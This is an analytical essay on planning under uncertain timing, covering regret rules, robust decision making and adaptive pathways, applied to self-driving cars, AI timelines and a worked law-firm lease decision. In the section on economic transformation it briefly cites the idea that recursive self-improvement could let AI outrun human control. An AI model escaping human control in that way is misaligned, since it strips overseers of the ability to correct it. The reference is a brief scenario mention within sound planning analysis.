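NESO kept the rule anyway because it distrusted the alternative of assigning probabilities. A gas shipper would probably give a low-carbon future a smaller probability than an offshore wind developer would, even if both were honest. Anyone who could adjust that probability could change which lines went ahead, and outsiders would struggle to detect the abuse. NESO also thought it improper to publish odds on government policy.

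It did add two safeguards. A committee of senior staff, with Ofgem observing, would review the close decisions. Analysts would also calculate how likely a scenario had to be for the recommended option to have the highest expected value. The same calculation gives a range of one third to 80% for the convertible garage. The committee could reject a recommendation that made sense only to someone almost certain of the Gone Green scenario.

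Mancarella and colleagues (2020), in a study for the operator, still judged least-worst regret "less risky" than using probabilities and suitable for a cautious planner. But by late 2024, NESO wanted to build more lines ahead of demand and doubted it could do so under such a cautious rule. According to its *CSNP Decision Making Tool*, it paid for a roughly three-month review of the alternatives, with a budget of £90,000.

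### The case for assigning probabilities

The review by Palmer, Lincoln and colleagues (2025) in *Economic Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* recommended replacing the rule with *robust Bayesian analysis*, in which planners give each scenario a probability, calculate the expected cost of each option, and then repeat the calculation with many other probabilities to see whether the best option changes. Zachary, one of the reviewers, had already criticised the old rule for nearly a decade.

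The reviewers tested both methods on an old network decision with five possible upgrades and four scenarios. Least-worst regret selected all five upgrades, which were also the cheapest choice under 99.4% of the probability combinations tried. The reviewers then raised the cost of that choice by £10 million in one scenario, an increase of 0.04%. Least-worst regret switched to four upgrades, which were now the cheapest choice under 57% of the combinations, while all five were cheapest under about 43%.

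This example is weaker evidence against the old rule than it seems. The £10 million was tiny beside the total cost, but it was nearly seven times the largest regret of the original choice, so any method should respond to it. The new method's advantage was that it showed planners how close the second decision was. The 57% depends on which combinations the analysts try, so it isn't the chance that the decision is right. It is more useful to know which probabilities would change the decision. In the original test, making all five upgrades was the cheapest option whenever one particular scenario had a probability of at least 10%, so planners could focus their debate on that scenario.

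Dent, Wilson and Zachary (2025), in a note written for the same review, argue that least-worst regret only seems to avoid judgements about probability. They call its objectivity "illusory" because someone has to decide which scenarios to include, and that decision treats any omitted scenario as impossible and gives all the included ones equal standing.

They also appeal to a theorem that Savage published in 1954, which shows that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if maximising an expected value under some set of probabilities. By 1972 Savage was listing minimax rules among the "ill-founded frequentistic devices" of statisticians who accept only long-run frequencies as probabilities (*Foundations of Statistics*). But other theorists have found conditions that lead to minimax regret instead. The two sides disagree mainly about whether an option that nobody picks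 may affect the choice between the others.

A firm can also combine the two approaches, because people who can't agree on a probability can often agree on a range. Suppose the garage partners agree only that the chance of early arrival is between 20% and 50%. They can calculate each design's average regret at every probability in that range and pick the design whose highest average is lowest. With the charging depot on the list, the highest averages are $6.0 million for the full-size garage, $5.0 million for the convertible, $6.5 million for the half-size and $9.6 million for the depot. The convertible is again the best choice, as it is without the depot.

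### Robust decision making

The return on a real garage depends on parking prices, conversion costs, interest rates and planning rules, as well as on when taxis arrive. Few people could give sensible probabilities for every combination. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, developed *robust decision making* for such problems and set it out in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003).

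The analysts start with a plan, often the one the organisation already favours, and ask the decision makers what result would count as failure. They list the uncertain quantities and use a computer model to test the plan under hundreds or thousands of combinations of their values, without saying how likely any combination is. Then they look for what the failures have in common. A convertible garage, for example, might lose money mainly when taxis arrive within 12 years and conversion costs more than half as much as a new building. The analysts change the plan to cope with those conditions and test it again. They wait until the end to ask whether the conditions that still cause failure are likely enough to justify paying for protection.

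De Neufville and colleagues averaged the 2,000 scenarios in their garage spreadsheet. A firm could apply Lempert's method to the same spreadsheet by examining the worst few hundred.

Lempert and two colleagues used the method for the Port of Los Angeles in 2012. The port had to decide whether to strengthen its facilities against extreme sea-level rise at their next upgrade or later. The researchers identified the conditions under which early strengthening would pay for itself, then compared them with the scientific evidence. Of the four facilities they studied, only a road crossing was a serious candidate for early work. A 2018 version of the study also included a full analysis with probabilities, which led to similar recommendations. Although the method did not find a better answer, it let the port see what it would have to believe about sea-level rise to justify the spending.

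### Adaptive pathways

A firm can use robust decision making to look for a plan that works in most futures. An *adaptive plan* commits the firm to a first step and specifies in advance the signals that will start, change or stop later steps. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (2013), by Marjolijn Haasnoot of the Dutch research institute Deltares and colleagues, describes a way to draw up such a plan.

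Planners first set their objectives and list the possible actions. For each action, they work out the conditions in which it would stop meeting the objectives. A sea wall might work until the sea has risen by half a metre, which could take 40 years in one scenario and 80 in another. They then draw a map of which actions can follow which, because some first steps leave few or no options later. The planners choose a route, do now whatever would keep the good alternatives available, and decide which conditions will trigger the later decisions.

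The Environment Agency, which manages flood defences in England, had begun applying the same idea to the Thames before Haasnoot's paper. Its 2012 plan for protecting London was to maintain and raise the existing defences first, track ten indicators such as sea level and the condition of the walls, and review the plan regularly, without committing to a replacement for the Thames Barrier. After a full review in 2023, the agency brought forward the date for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. It now intends to decide on the barrier's future by 2040. The plan already included the higher walls, so the agency could change the date without starting again.

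Sea level is an unusually convenient thing to monitor, because it changes slowly and tide gauges measure it well. A firm watching AI needs a trigger that leaves enough time to act. If an owner must finish converting a garage by the time robotaxis reach a share S of local driving, the share is growing at a rate g a year, and conversion takes L years including permission, the trigger should be no higher than

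S/(1 + g)^L.

If the critical share is 10% and the conversion takes three years, the trigger is about 3% when the share grows 50% a year and about 1.3% when it doubles every year. At 1.3%, a single company entering the city could reach the trigger, so the owner will get more false alarms. When the trigger is reached, the owner should therefore hold a meeting to review current quotes and forecasts, rather than start the conversion automatically.

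### What the methods cost, and when to use expected value

A regret table takes almost no work once the firm has estimated its payoffs, but the estimates can take a long time. NESO's model takes about 50 minutes to simulate one future, so testing ten plans in 1,000 futures, as robust decision making might require, would take one machine nearly a year. A spreadsheet model of a garage can do as many runs in seconds. For a property firm, most of the cost would be analysts' time and the hours managers spend agreeing on what counts as failure. Palmer and colleagues thought robust decision making handled uncertainty well but marked it down as complex and hard to explain to the public.

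Adaptive plans are cheap to start but have to continue for decades. If an analyst costing $1,000 a day spent two days a quarter checking the triggers, the firm would pay $8,000 a year, which is very little compared with the cost of a $20 million garage. Keeping the alternatives open costs more, since the firm may have to pay for flat floors or hold land, for example. Monitoring also has to continue when management changes, and it is wasted if nobody has the authority to act on a trigger.

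Dent and colleagues think most of these methods are unnecessary when the possible futures are fairly well understood and the choices are few and clear. They put Britain's network decisions in that category, and a developer choosing among three garages probably belongs there too. A firm in that position can calculate expected value for a range of probabilities in an afternoon. The longer methods are more useful when decisions depend on one another over many years, or when the people who must approve the plan will not accept anyone's forecast.

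Plain expected value is also better for a firm that makes many similar decisions, because the expected losses from minimax regret's caution add up. If the chance of early arrival is really 10%, the convertible garage is worth $1.4 million less on average than the full-size one, so a company that followed the rule at 20 sites would give up $28 million on average. However, firms usually rely on averages because good luck at one site offsets bad luck at another. That holds for construction delays and local competition, but if self-driving taxis spread quickly across the country, all 20 garages could lose their customers within a few years of each other.

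## Do the lessons of self-driving cars apply to advanced AI?

Any plan made when timing is uncertain starts from a range of dates. A garage owner who heard in 2016 that driverless taxis would be common by 2021 has good reason to distrust anyone who now says AI will do most office work by 2030.

According to the argument from analogy, most of the people who gave early dates for self-driving cars had something to sell. Their demonstrations were good but covered the easy part of driving, and the rare, difficult situations took many more years. Even where the cars worked, cost and regulation kept them to a tiny share of travel. Advanced AI also has eager sellers, good demonstrations and cautious customers, so, the argument goes, firms should add years to every date they hear, and a law firm choosing between office leases should sign the long one.

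The argument is much stronger for the date when AI changes demand than for the date when AI becomes capable.

### Interested forecasters

AI developers do gain from early dates, which help them raise money and recruit. But if a firm ignores the developers, it has to rely on other people's forecasts, and most of those have moved earlier too. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, reviewed the main ones for RAND:

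| Forecast | Earlier median | Later median |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers: machines outperform people at every task | 2060, asked in 2022 | 2047, asked in 2023 |
| Metaculus users: AGI | About 2070, in 2020 | About 2033, in early 2026 |
| Ajeya Cotra's model, based on the computing power of the brain | About 2050, in 2020 | About 2030, with newer data |

Musk's dates for self-driving cars moved later as each one approached, but forecast dates for AGI have moved earlier. This is some evidence against treating the two cases alike, but it isn't proof, because AGI has not arrived and nobody can yet score the forecasts. Sarma and colleagues also mention limited data suggesting that older forecasts put AGI 15 to 25 years away whenever they were made. Researchers who answer surveys may be unusually optimistic about their field, and some people who bet on prediction markets have a stake in AI companies.

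### Hard last steps

A car that can handle 90% of trips still needs a driver for the rest, and its rare mistakes can kill people. Office software can be useful long before it is reliable, because a person can check a draft before it reaches the client.

Checking is easiest in mathematics, where a computer can verify every step of a proof written in the programming language Lean. Nobody can check a litigation strategy that way. In October 2026 OpenAI released full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. About 42% came with a complete Lean proof, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026).

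Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

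The last steps of automation may be as hard for some office work as they were for driving. A law firm could estimate how many of its employees do work that is easy to check, such as comparing contracts with a template, and expect AI to affect those jobs first.

### Adoption without a fleet

The analogy between self-driving cars and AI mostly fails on speed of adoption. Waymo has to put cars in each new city, and households keep their cars for more than a decade. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and a law firm can give all its lawyers a new model within days of its release. AI does need chips, data centres and electricity, which take years to build, but the law firm doesn't have to build them.

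Self-driving software also does one job, while a new general model may be better than the last at drafting contracts, writing code and reviewing accounts. A landlord who lets space to lawyers, accountants and software companies would normally expect some to do well when others do badly. If the same model reduces all three tenants' need for staff, the mix of tenants gives much less protection.

The rest of the analogy holds up better. Someone still has to take responsibility for a wrong diagnosis or bad legal advice, and a firm has to reorganise its work before it can manage with fewer people. Hospitals bought image-reading software and went on hiring radiologists. Kapoor and colleagues mention bans on legal advice from AI, and clinical trials that take years however quickly AI finds a drug. Sarma and colleagues cite studies finding that productivity across American manufacturing rose two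 to four decades after factories adopted electricity. They doubt that AI will take as long, partly because software spreads faster and partly because a capable system, unlike a self-driving car, could help with its own introduction, for example by drafting the application to a regulator.

The length of this delay can matter as much to a firm as the date when AI becomes capable of the work. Suppose AI can do most legal work by 2033, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI. A law firm whose 15-year lease ends in 2041 will pay for empty desks if it needs fewer people before then. If the change takes until 2048, the lease will have ended seven years earlier.

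### Forecasts that were too slow

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, an employee of the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's internal Claude models. The hypothesis concerns how the prime numbers are spaced and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize.

A year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had published a survey asking experts how likely AI was to solve one of these problems by 2040. According to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the experts gave it an 81% chance and another quarter gave it 30%. If the chance were the same every year until 2040, those forecasts would mean about 10.5% and 2.4% a year, so even the more optimistic group would have thought a solution by late 2026 unlikely. The lower forecast now looks far too cautious, though one event can't show that a 10% forecast was wrong. The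 experts may also have meant a solution in which AI did more of the work alone than it did here.

djbinder's *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026) describes dozens of other open problems that AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, solved around then within a few months. djbinder sees no precedent for this in the history of science. OpenAI's October release alone included proofs for 90 of the 500 problems that AI systems rank highest in mathematics, according to Leech and colleagues. Few mathematicians had expected AI to do as well as it did at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026). Five years before OpenAI's October release, AI systems struggled with word problems for young children.

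Mathematics is an unusually favourable case. Proofs are easier to check than most professional work and need no regulator's approval, and failed attempts harm nobody. Leech and colleagues estimate that each of OpenAI's results took very roughly $100 to $1,000 of computing, so a developer can afford to fail often. OpenAI's model tried about 4,000 problems and solved or partly solved about 9% of them.

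The results also show that a capability can arrive long before it affects demand. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical implications of any of the 372 results, though he expected some to follow once mathematicians understood the ideas. A firm that cancelled its lease because of news about the Riemann hypothesis would repeat Hinton's mistake about radiologists, which was to assume that demand would change soon after the capability arrived.

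Forecasts of what AI can do have therefore been too early for driving and too late for mathematics. If a firm responds by adding five years to every date, it will correct errors like those in the driving forecasts but worsen errors like those in the mathematics forecasts. It would do better to widen its range for the capability date in both directions, and to assign more probability to early dates for work that is easy to check. The self-driving record still applies directly to a garage, because the garage's value depends on self-driving cars.

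### OpenAI's date of March 2028

In autumn 2025 OpenAI set goals of building an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and an automated AI researcher by March 2028. It says it met the first goal on time. OpenAI both defined that goal and judged whether it had met it, and its definition of an intern only requires carrying out well-defined tasks under human direction. Still, Ford and Tesla could also have defined "robotaxi" generously, and they missed their deadlines anyway.

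OpenAI's exact expectations for 2028 are unclear. The Decoder described the goal as "a fully autonomous AI researcher", but in September 2026 the company wrote of a system that works "under human supervision", which would be easier to build.

Automating most of AI research would speed it up less than one might expect. OpenAI points out that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of its researchers' time and become the bottleneck. If agents did 80% of the work instantly and people took as long as they do now on the other 20%, research would go five times as fast. High-level planning still makes up a tiny fraction of what OpenAI's agents produce.

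Safety concerns could also delay advanced AI. OpenAI paused some training in summer 2026 after a security incident, and it admits that it does not yet know how to safely reach full *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI builds its own successors. But a pause may delay AI less than California's suspension delayed Cruise. When OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model in August, the computing devoted to that class of model fell by 59% in a week, but work on other models made up for about 85% of the drop.

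For a downstream firm, March 2028 is a capability date for one occupation, research. OpenAI has already deployed such systems among its own staff, and its median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day by mid-August. The 2028 date does not indicate when lawyers or accountants will need fewer desks, but if automated research makes models better at everything, the capability dates for other work could follow quickly.

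### Institutions that set the pace

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society. They argue that when people notice the effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. Two of them had earlier compared AI with electricity and the internet in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*.

On this view, a firm should expect capable models to be widely available soon, but demand for its assets to change later and at a pace that varies by profession. The law firm should follow the rules on who may give legal advice at least as closely as it follows new models.

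This is probably the best guide to demand dates for most offices, but it has two weaknesses. First, a new competitor has no old organisation to change. If a company with ten lawyers and a lot of software can take clients from a firm with 500, the larger firm's landlord could lose rent even if that firm is slow to change. Second, rules can change suddenly, and Kapoor and colleagues want some of them to. They argue that bans on AI legal advice and resistance to self-driving cars protect the status quo and hold back progress. A single state vote to lift such a ban could bring a law firm's demand date forward by years.

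### The RAND review

Sarma and colleagues separate three stages, close to the capability, deployment and demand dates, rather than picking a single date. Their example is a researcher who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045. Both could be right, in which case the law firm can safely sign its lease until 2041.

They advise planners to treat forecasts as scenarios to prepare for, and to set triggers for reconsidering their plans, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own or automating more than half of AI research. They think workforce policy can wait until effects on jobs are visible. Waiting suits a firm's graduate hiring, which it can change every year, but not its lease, which commits it for longer.

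The review was written for American policymakers. Language models drafted most of its text, and the researchers checked the citations. The review also assumes that investment in AI will continue, and it barely explores a long stagnation, which is the outcome that a utility building power plants for data centres has most reason to fear.

| | Capability date | Deployment date | Demand date |
|---|---|---|---|
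| OpenAI | March 2028 for AI research | Under way inside the company | None given |
| Kapoor and colleagues | Soon for checkable work, later for open-ended work | Models soon widely available, full use much slower | Depends on law, professional rules and reorganisation |
| Sarma and colleagues | A wide range, from the next few years to mid-century | Probably faster than electricity | Possibly many years after capability |

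### If the economy changes beyond recognition

Some people expect AI to have much larger effects than emptier offices. Fortune (2026) describes the idea that recursive self-improvement could set off an "intelligence explosion", in which AI quickly outruns human control. In a milder version, the economy grows many times faster than it does today.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a model of how the growth could happen. AI automates some tasks, so the economy produces more. People invest part of the extra output in more computing and research, which lets AI automate more tasks. Expanding data centres and factories quickly is expensive, which slows this loop. Users can also include an input in fixed supply, such as land or natural resources, which may hold growth back as automation advances.

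If land stays scarce, a garage site could keep its value even after the garage loses its customers. A developer worried about losing customers might therefore prefer to own the land and build something cheap on it. But city-centre land is expensive partly because people travel there to work, so its value could also fall if fewer people did.

A firm should weight a dramatic scenario by how much its own choice would change the outcome. If AI takes all of a law firm's clients, the firm loses its business whichever lease it signed. The lease affects only the rent it still owes, so in this scenario only that rent should count in choosing a lease.

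The value of building, compared with not building, is the sum over all scenarios of

p × d × m,

where p is the scenario's probability, d is the difference that building makes to the firm in money, and m is how much a dollar would matter to the owners in that scenario, compared with a dollar in the other scenarios. If d or m is close to zero, the scenario hardly affects the decision, however likely it is.

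Suppose the developer of the $20 million garage thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will transform the economy in year 5 and end the garage's income, causing a loss of $12.0 million. Otherwise, parking demand is equally likely to end in year 25 or year 40, and the garage makes $2.6 million on average.

| Value of a dollar in the transformed economy | Value of building |
|---|---|
| The same as in the others | −$0.3 million |
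| Half as much | +$0.9 million |
| Nothing | +$2.1 million |

The developer should build if a dollar in the transformed economy is worth less to its owners than about 87% of a dollar in the other scenarios. It might well be worth less, because the owners could be far richer or a catastrophe could leave them with nothing to buy.

### Objections to ignoring the extreme scenario

The owners may not be richer. An investor with shares in AI companies probably would be, but a developer who owns only garages and offices would lose income from all of them at once. A dollar would then matter more to the developer. If it mattered twice as much, building the garage would be worth −$2.7 million. Epoch AI's model leaves open whether workers displaced by AI find other work or lose their jobs for good, so it doesn't determine who would have money to spend.

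Cash could also become more useful. In a fast-growing economy, a developer who had not built the garage could invest the $20 million at a high return. If investments returned 20% a year instead of 8% for the first five years, the loss from building, measured in year 5, would be about $35 million instead of $18 million. This rough doubling would cancel the effect of each dollar mattering half as much. The developer should then treat the transformed economy like any other scenario, and not build.

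When a firm goes bankrupt, somebody else may bear the loss. If a law firm collapses, its partners may owe little of the remaining rent, so the collapse hardly matters to them compared with their landlord. The same is true of a developer who has borrowed most of the cost of a garage. Owners who leave out every scenario in which they go bankrupt are taking risks with their lenders' money, so lenders should do their own calculations. A public utility has even less excuse for leaving out these scenarios, because its customers will still need electricity and may have to pay for the idle plants.

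A firm may dismiss a scenario as irrelevant because it is unpleasant. Sarma and colleagues warn against planning for "comfortable, seemingly probable futures" and argue that preparing for hard scenarios often helps in easier ones. For example, a developer who borrows less to prepare for an extreme scenario would also be safer in an ordinary recession.

Firms that leave the extreme scenario out of their plans should still consider some early dates. AI could halve a law firm's need for junior staff by 2033 while courts, clients and rents stay much as they are. The firm would still be in business, and a dollar would matter as much as it does now. With a 15-year lease instead of a five-year one, it would pay for the empty desks until 2041.

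## What would a plan for one firm look like?

Suppose a law firm needs offices for the 15 years from January 2027. AI may let it do the same work with half as many people, but the partners don't know when. They can plan in seven steps: name the demand date, list the choices, price the flexibility, compare the decision rules, set triggers, fix review dates, and decide who bears the loss. The firm and its rents are invented, but real leases from 2025 and 2026 give some idea of how realistic they are.

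### Naming the demand date

For this firm, the demand date is the year when its need for space halves. The partners consider three possibilities: this happens after year 5 (the end of 2031), after year 10 (the end of 2036), or not at all within the 15 years.

Cresa, a property broker that works only for tenants, reports in *Today's Legal Sector* (2026) that AI can cut a junior lawyer's ten-hour task to two and a half hours. But it also found that AI had not influenced law firms' recent decisions about office space. Law-firm leasing rose 23% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Cornfield's *U.S. Law Firms on Pace for Another Record Year of Office Leasing* (2026).

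Halving is also a severe assumption. Cresa examined 154 leases of more than 50,000 square feet that law firms in the United States and Canada had signed since the start of 2024. In 49 of them the firm took less space, by an average of 22% if it stayed in its building and 29% if it moved. Those cuts had little to do with AI, so they don't rule out a larger one later. But the partners should test a smaller fall too.

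### Listing the choices

The firm has three offers:

- A fixed 15-year lease costs $5.0 million a year.
- A 15-year lease with a *break right*, which lets the firm give back half the space at the end of year 5, costs $5.4 million a year. Using the right costs a $5 million fee, after which the remaining half costs $2.5 million a year.
- A series of five-year leases costs $5.8 million a year, or half that for half the space.

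If the firm has space it doesn't need and can't give back, it sublets it for 40% of the rent. These are the totals over 15 years, in millions of dollars and without discounting:

| | Need halves after year 5 | Need halves after year 10 | Need never halves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lease | 65 | 70 | 75 |
| Break right | 57 | 75.6 | 81 |
| Five-year leases | 58 | 72.5 | 87 |

In the first column, the firm with the fixed lease pays $75 million in rent and gets back $1 million a year for ten years from subletting. With the break right, it pays $27 million for the first five years, the $5 million fee, and $25 million for the other ten. If the need halves after year 10, the firm can't use the break right because its only date has passed.

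A break at year 5 of a 15-year lease is earlier than most tenants get. In Britain, tenants can typically leave at year 5 of a ten-year lease or year 10 of a 15-year one, according to CBRE Investment Management's *U.K. lease events show occupier demand continues strong* (2025). The US government, a very large tenant, often signs for a "firm" term followed by a "soft" one, such as 15 years and then five. It can leave during the soft term if it gives notice, according to *Government Lease Terminations Under DOGE*, a guide by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. If it leaves during the firm term, courts routinely make it pay all the rent due for the rest of that term.

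Law firms that move typically sign leases of ten years or more so that the landlord will finance the fit-out, according to the broker JLL's *Law Firm Report* (Homa, Adkins and Akridge, 2026). A firm on five-year leases would have to pay for more of its own walls and wiring, and the $5.8 million may understate that cost.

### Pricing the flexibility

The break right costs an extra $0.4 million a year, which adds up to $2 million by the end of year 5 and $6 million over the whole lease if the firm never uses it. If the need halves after year 5, the firm saves $8 million compared with the fixed lease.

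The partners should negotiate the fee as carefully as the rent. Landlords commonly set it to recover the free rent, brokers' commissions and fit-out costs they have not yet earned back. Fit-out allowances are now well above their pre-pandemic level, so landlords have more to recover. If the fee were $7.5 million and the two later outcomes were equally likely, the break right would not be the cheapest choice on average, whatever the probability of early halving.

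The firm could also ask for the later break common in Britain. Suppose the landlord charged $5.2 million a year for a lease with a break at year 10. The break fee might be $2.5 million, because the landlord would have a third of its costs left to recover instead of two-thirds. The three totals would be $61.8 million, $67 million and $78 million. This lease would cost $3.2 million less than the fixed one if the need halves early. If it doesn't, and the two later outcomes are equally likely, the two leases would cost the same on average. These prices are guesses, so the partners would need a real quotation.

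### Comparing the rules

A firm that follows minimax regret picks the break right from the three original offers. The break right's largest regret is $6 million, in the scenario where the need never halves, compared with $8 million for the fixed lease and $12 million for the five-year leases.

A firm that minimises its expected cost would choose the break right over the fixed lease only if it put the chance that its need halves after year 5 above about 42%. If p is that chance and the other two scenarios are equally likely, the expected cost in millions of dollars is 72.5 − 7.5p for the fixed lease and 78.3 − 21.3p for the break right.

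The partners can compare that figure with published timelines. The Metaculus forecasts imply roughly a 10% chance of AGI each year. If the firm's need for space halved as soon as AGI arrived, the chance of halving would be 41% in the first five years and 24% in the next five. The fixed lease would then cost $69.7 million on average, and the lease with a break right would cost $69.9 million. With the slower expert forecasts, at about 2% a year, the fixed lease would be $4.6 million cheaper. The firm would take time to shrink after AGI arrived, which favours the fixed lease. But AI well short of AGI might halve a law firm's staff, which favours the break right. The partners' views on those two points matter more than which AGI forecast they believe.

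The choice also depends on the terms of the leases. Each row below changes one assumption:

| Assumption changed | Largest regret, fixed lease | Largest regret, break right | Chance of early halving at which the break right becomes cheaper on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $8.0m | $6.0m | 42% |
| Break-right rent of $5.2m a year | $9.0m | $3.0m | 24% |
| Break-right rent of $5.6m a year | $7.0m | $9.0m | 55% |
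| Subletting recovers 20% of rent | $13.0m | $6.0m | 31% |
| Subletting recovers 60% of rent | $3.0m | $6.0m | 66% |
| Need falls by a quarter, fee halves | $3.0m | $6.0m | 66% |
| Costs discounted at 8% a year | $1.9m | $3.4m | 64% |

Under minimax regret, the firm should switch to the fixed lease if the premium rises above $0.5 million a year or if it can sublet for more than 48% of its rent.

The subletting rate is hard to predict because it depends on why the firm has spare space. In October 2026 the management of Weil, Gotshal & Manges, a large New York law firm, recommended closing it after dozens of partners had left. The closure would probably put 447,000 square feet of good offices on the market, but Manhattan was so short of space that *Weil, Gotshal's Collapse Perfectly Timed for Manhattan's Office Market* (Getlen, 2026) described the timing as ideal for the landlord. In a market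 like that, a firm that shrinks alone could sublet for far more than 40%. If AI halved every law firm's need for space in the same year, they would all be subletting at once, and even 20% might be optimistic. The partners should therefore use a low rate for the scenarios in which AI causes the surplus.

Finding a tenant also takes time. Cresa reports that landlords needed 16 to 21 months to let good offices in early 2026, compared with about 14 in 2019. If the spare half stood empty for 18 months of the ten years, the firm would need a subtenant paying 47% of the rent to recover 40% overall.

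Discounting matters because the firm pays the premium from the first year but saves nothing until the sixth. At any discount rate above about 3%, a firm that follows minimax regret would choose the fixed lease over the break right. Annual rent increases offset part of this effect, but with 3% increases and an 8% discount rate, the firm would still choose the fixed lease.

When the year-10 break is added as a fourth choice, it has the smallest largest regret, at $4.8 million without discounting and $1.7 million with it. With discounting, the fixed lease's largest regret is only $0.2 million higher, well within the error of the guessed prices. The partners should therefore ask for the year-10 break first and take the fixed lease if the landlord wants much more for the break. They should pay for the year-5 break only if they think early halving is more likely than not, or expect subletting to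 be very poor.

### Setting triggers

If the firm buys a break right, it needs to know in time whether to use it. A score on an AI benchmark is a poor trigger because benchmarks are standard tests of what models can do, and the partners can't convert a score into a number of desks. Benchmarks also tend to use questions whose answers are easy to check, whereas much legal advice is hard to check. New models arrive so often that a threshold chosen in 2027 might be passed within months.

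The firm's own records are better evidence. Billed hours per head should fall before the number of staff does, because a firm with less work takes time to shrink. Cresa cites a Thomson Reuters Institute estimate that AI could save each lawyer nearly 240 hours a year, about 13% of a 1,900-hour target. If the hours needed for the same work fell by 13% every year and clients sent no extra work, the total hours needed would halve in five years. If client work grew by 4% a year, it would take seven years. In the first case, hours would be down by a third after three years. A fall of that size while the flow of cases stayed steady would be a reasonable trigger for a full review.

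Client contract terms are a second trigger, because they determine whether the firm gains from using fewer people. If a client pays $700 an hour, the firm loses $168,000 a year in fees when a lawyer saves 240 hours and can't fill them with other paid work. If the client pays a fixed fee, the firm keeps the saving and has a reason to hire fewer people. The partners might call a review when fixed fees pass half of the firm's income. Billed hours would then be a less useful measure, so lawyers would have to keep recording their time even when no client pays by the hour.

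Staffing at other firms gives an earlier but less reliable warning. K&L Gates planned to cut 10% of its support staff, following cuts at Clifford Chance, Baker McKenzie and BCLP (Winter, 2026, *K&L Gates to axe 10% of support staff*). AI may have played a part, but law firms have been reducing support staff for decades. Cresa estimates that firms typically had two lawyers per support worker in the 1990s and have three or four now. Even if AI replaced no lawyers, a firm with 200 lawyers that went from two per support worker to four would lose 50 of its 300 people.

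How much firms spend on AI is an even weaker signal. Kirkland & Ellis is putting $500 million into AI and opened offices in Nashville and Tokyo over the past year. Dozens of other firms have expanded while spending more on AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Bet on Both AI and Humans, for Now* (2026).

The partners also need a trigger unrelated to AI. *5 Takeaways From Weil Gotshal's Collapse* (Lat, 2026) attributes Weil's fall to profits that grew more slowly than its rivals', which a firm watching only its AI measures would have missed. After Weil's highest-paid partner left in September, Lat, a legal journalist, reassured a student due to start there in 2027. The recommendation to close came the next month.

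### Fixing review dates

The partners should count back from the last day on which they can give notice, because they can lose the right by being late. Under English law, every step in using a break must be on time unless the lease provides otherwise, according to LexisNexis' *Break options and notices*. If the firm bought the year-5 break with 12 months' notice, its calendar would be:

| Date | What the partners do |
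|---|---|
| Each January from 2028 | Record hours per head, the share of fixed fees, staff numbers and local sublet rents |
| December 2029 | Hold a full review and ask the landlord what it would pay to cancel the break |
| June 2030 | Decide |
| 31 December 2030 | Last day to give notice |
| 31 December 2031 | Hand back half the space |

With a year-10 break, every date after the first row would be five years later.

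The firm therefore has to decide a year before its need might halve. Shorter notice would let it see more evidence first. Many US government leases allow the tenant to leave on 90 or 120 days' notice after an initial period when it can't cancel, according to BOMA, which represents building owners. A private landlord would probably charge for shorter notice, since it would have much less time to find another tenant.

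The December 2029 meeting is partly for bargaining. CBRE Investment Management looked at leases in its own British portfolio that were due to reach a break or expire in 2023 or 2024. Of these, 37% by rental value had the break removed or the lease extended beforehand. The sample was small and mixed shops and warehouses with offices, but it suggests that a tenant can use a break to get better terms without leaving. The tenant's position is weaker when rents are rising, because the landlord can replace it more easily.

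A review should also establish which rooms the firm still needs, because tenants can waste their exit rights by sending notices to landlords before asking staff. The US government had plenty of exit rights in 2025, when the agency that rents its offices sent landlords about 900 termination notices. The agency began withdrawing hundreds within weeks and, according to Facilitiesnet's *DOGE’s Impact Less Than Expected*, completed only about 30%. CoStar's *DOGE overstated federal lease savings, watchdog says* reports that a federal watchdog later found that officials had overstated the savings by $80 million.

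A lease can also tie a break to a stated event instead of a date, according to LexisNexis' *Break options*. A landlord is unlikely to accept the firm's own staff numbers as the event, since the partners control them, but might accept one they don't control, such as a change in the rules on who may give legal advice. The partners should also check whether the break right belongs only to the original tenant, because such a right normally lapses if the firm transfers the lease, which could happen in a merger.

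### Deciding who bears the loss

If the firm's need for space halves, it bears nearly all the loss under the fixed lease. With the break right, the landlord takes back half the space and may struggle to let it, so the premium and the fee compensate the landlord for that risk.

The landlord may also ask for security in case the firm fails. Cryan and Neely (2026) report in *New generation of AI tenants rewrites culture of office leasing* that some AI start-ups negotiate short leases or termination clauses, and that landlords sometimes ask them for a deposit of three years' rent instead of the usual four to six months. Three years' rent on the fixed lease would be $15 million. If the firm could otherwise earn 8% on the money, the deposit would cost it $1.2 million a year, three times the premium for the break right. A landlord would probably ask an established law firm for less, but the firm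 should count any extra deposit as part of the price of flexibility.

The partners also have to divide the loss among themselves. A partner who retires at the end of 2031 would help pay the $2 million premium for the year-5 break but get nothing from it. If the need then halved, the remaining partners would pay the fee and still spend $10 million less over the next ten years than under the fixed lease. Older partners therefore have a reason to vote for the fixed lease whatever they think of AI, unless the partners who expect to be there in 2032 agree to pay the premium out of their own share of the profits.
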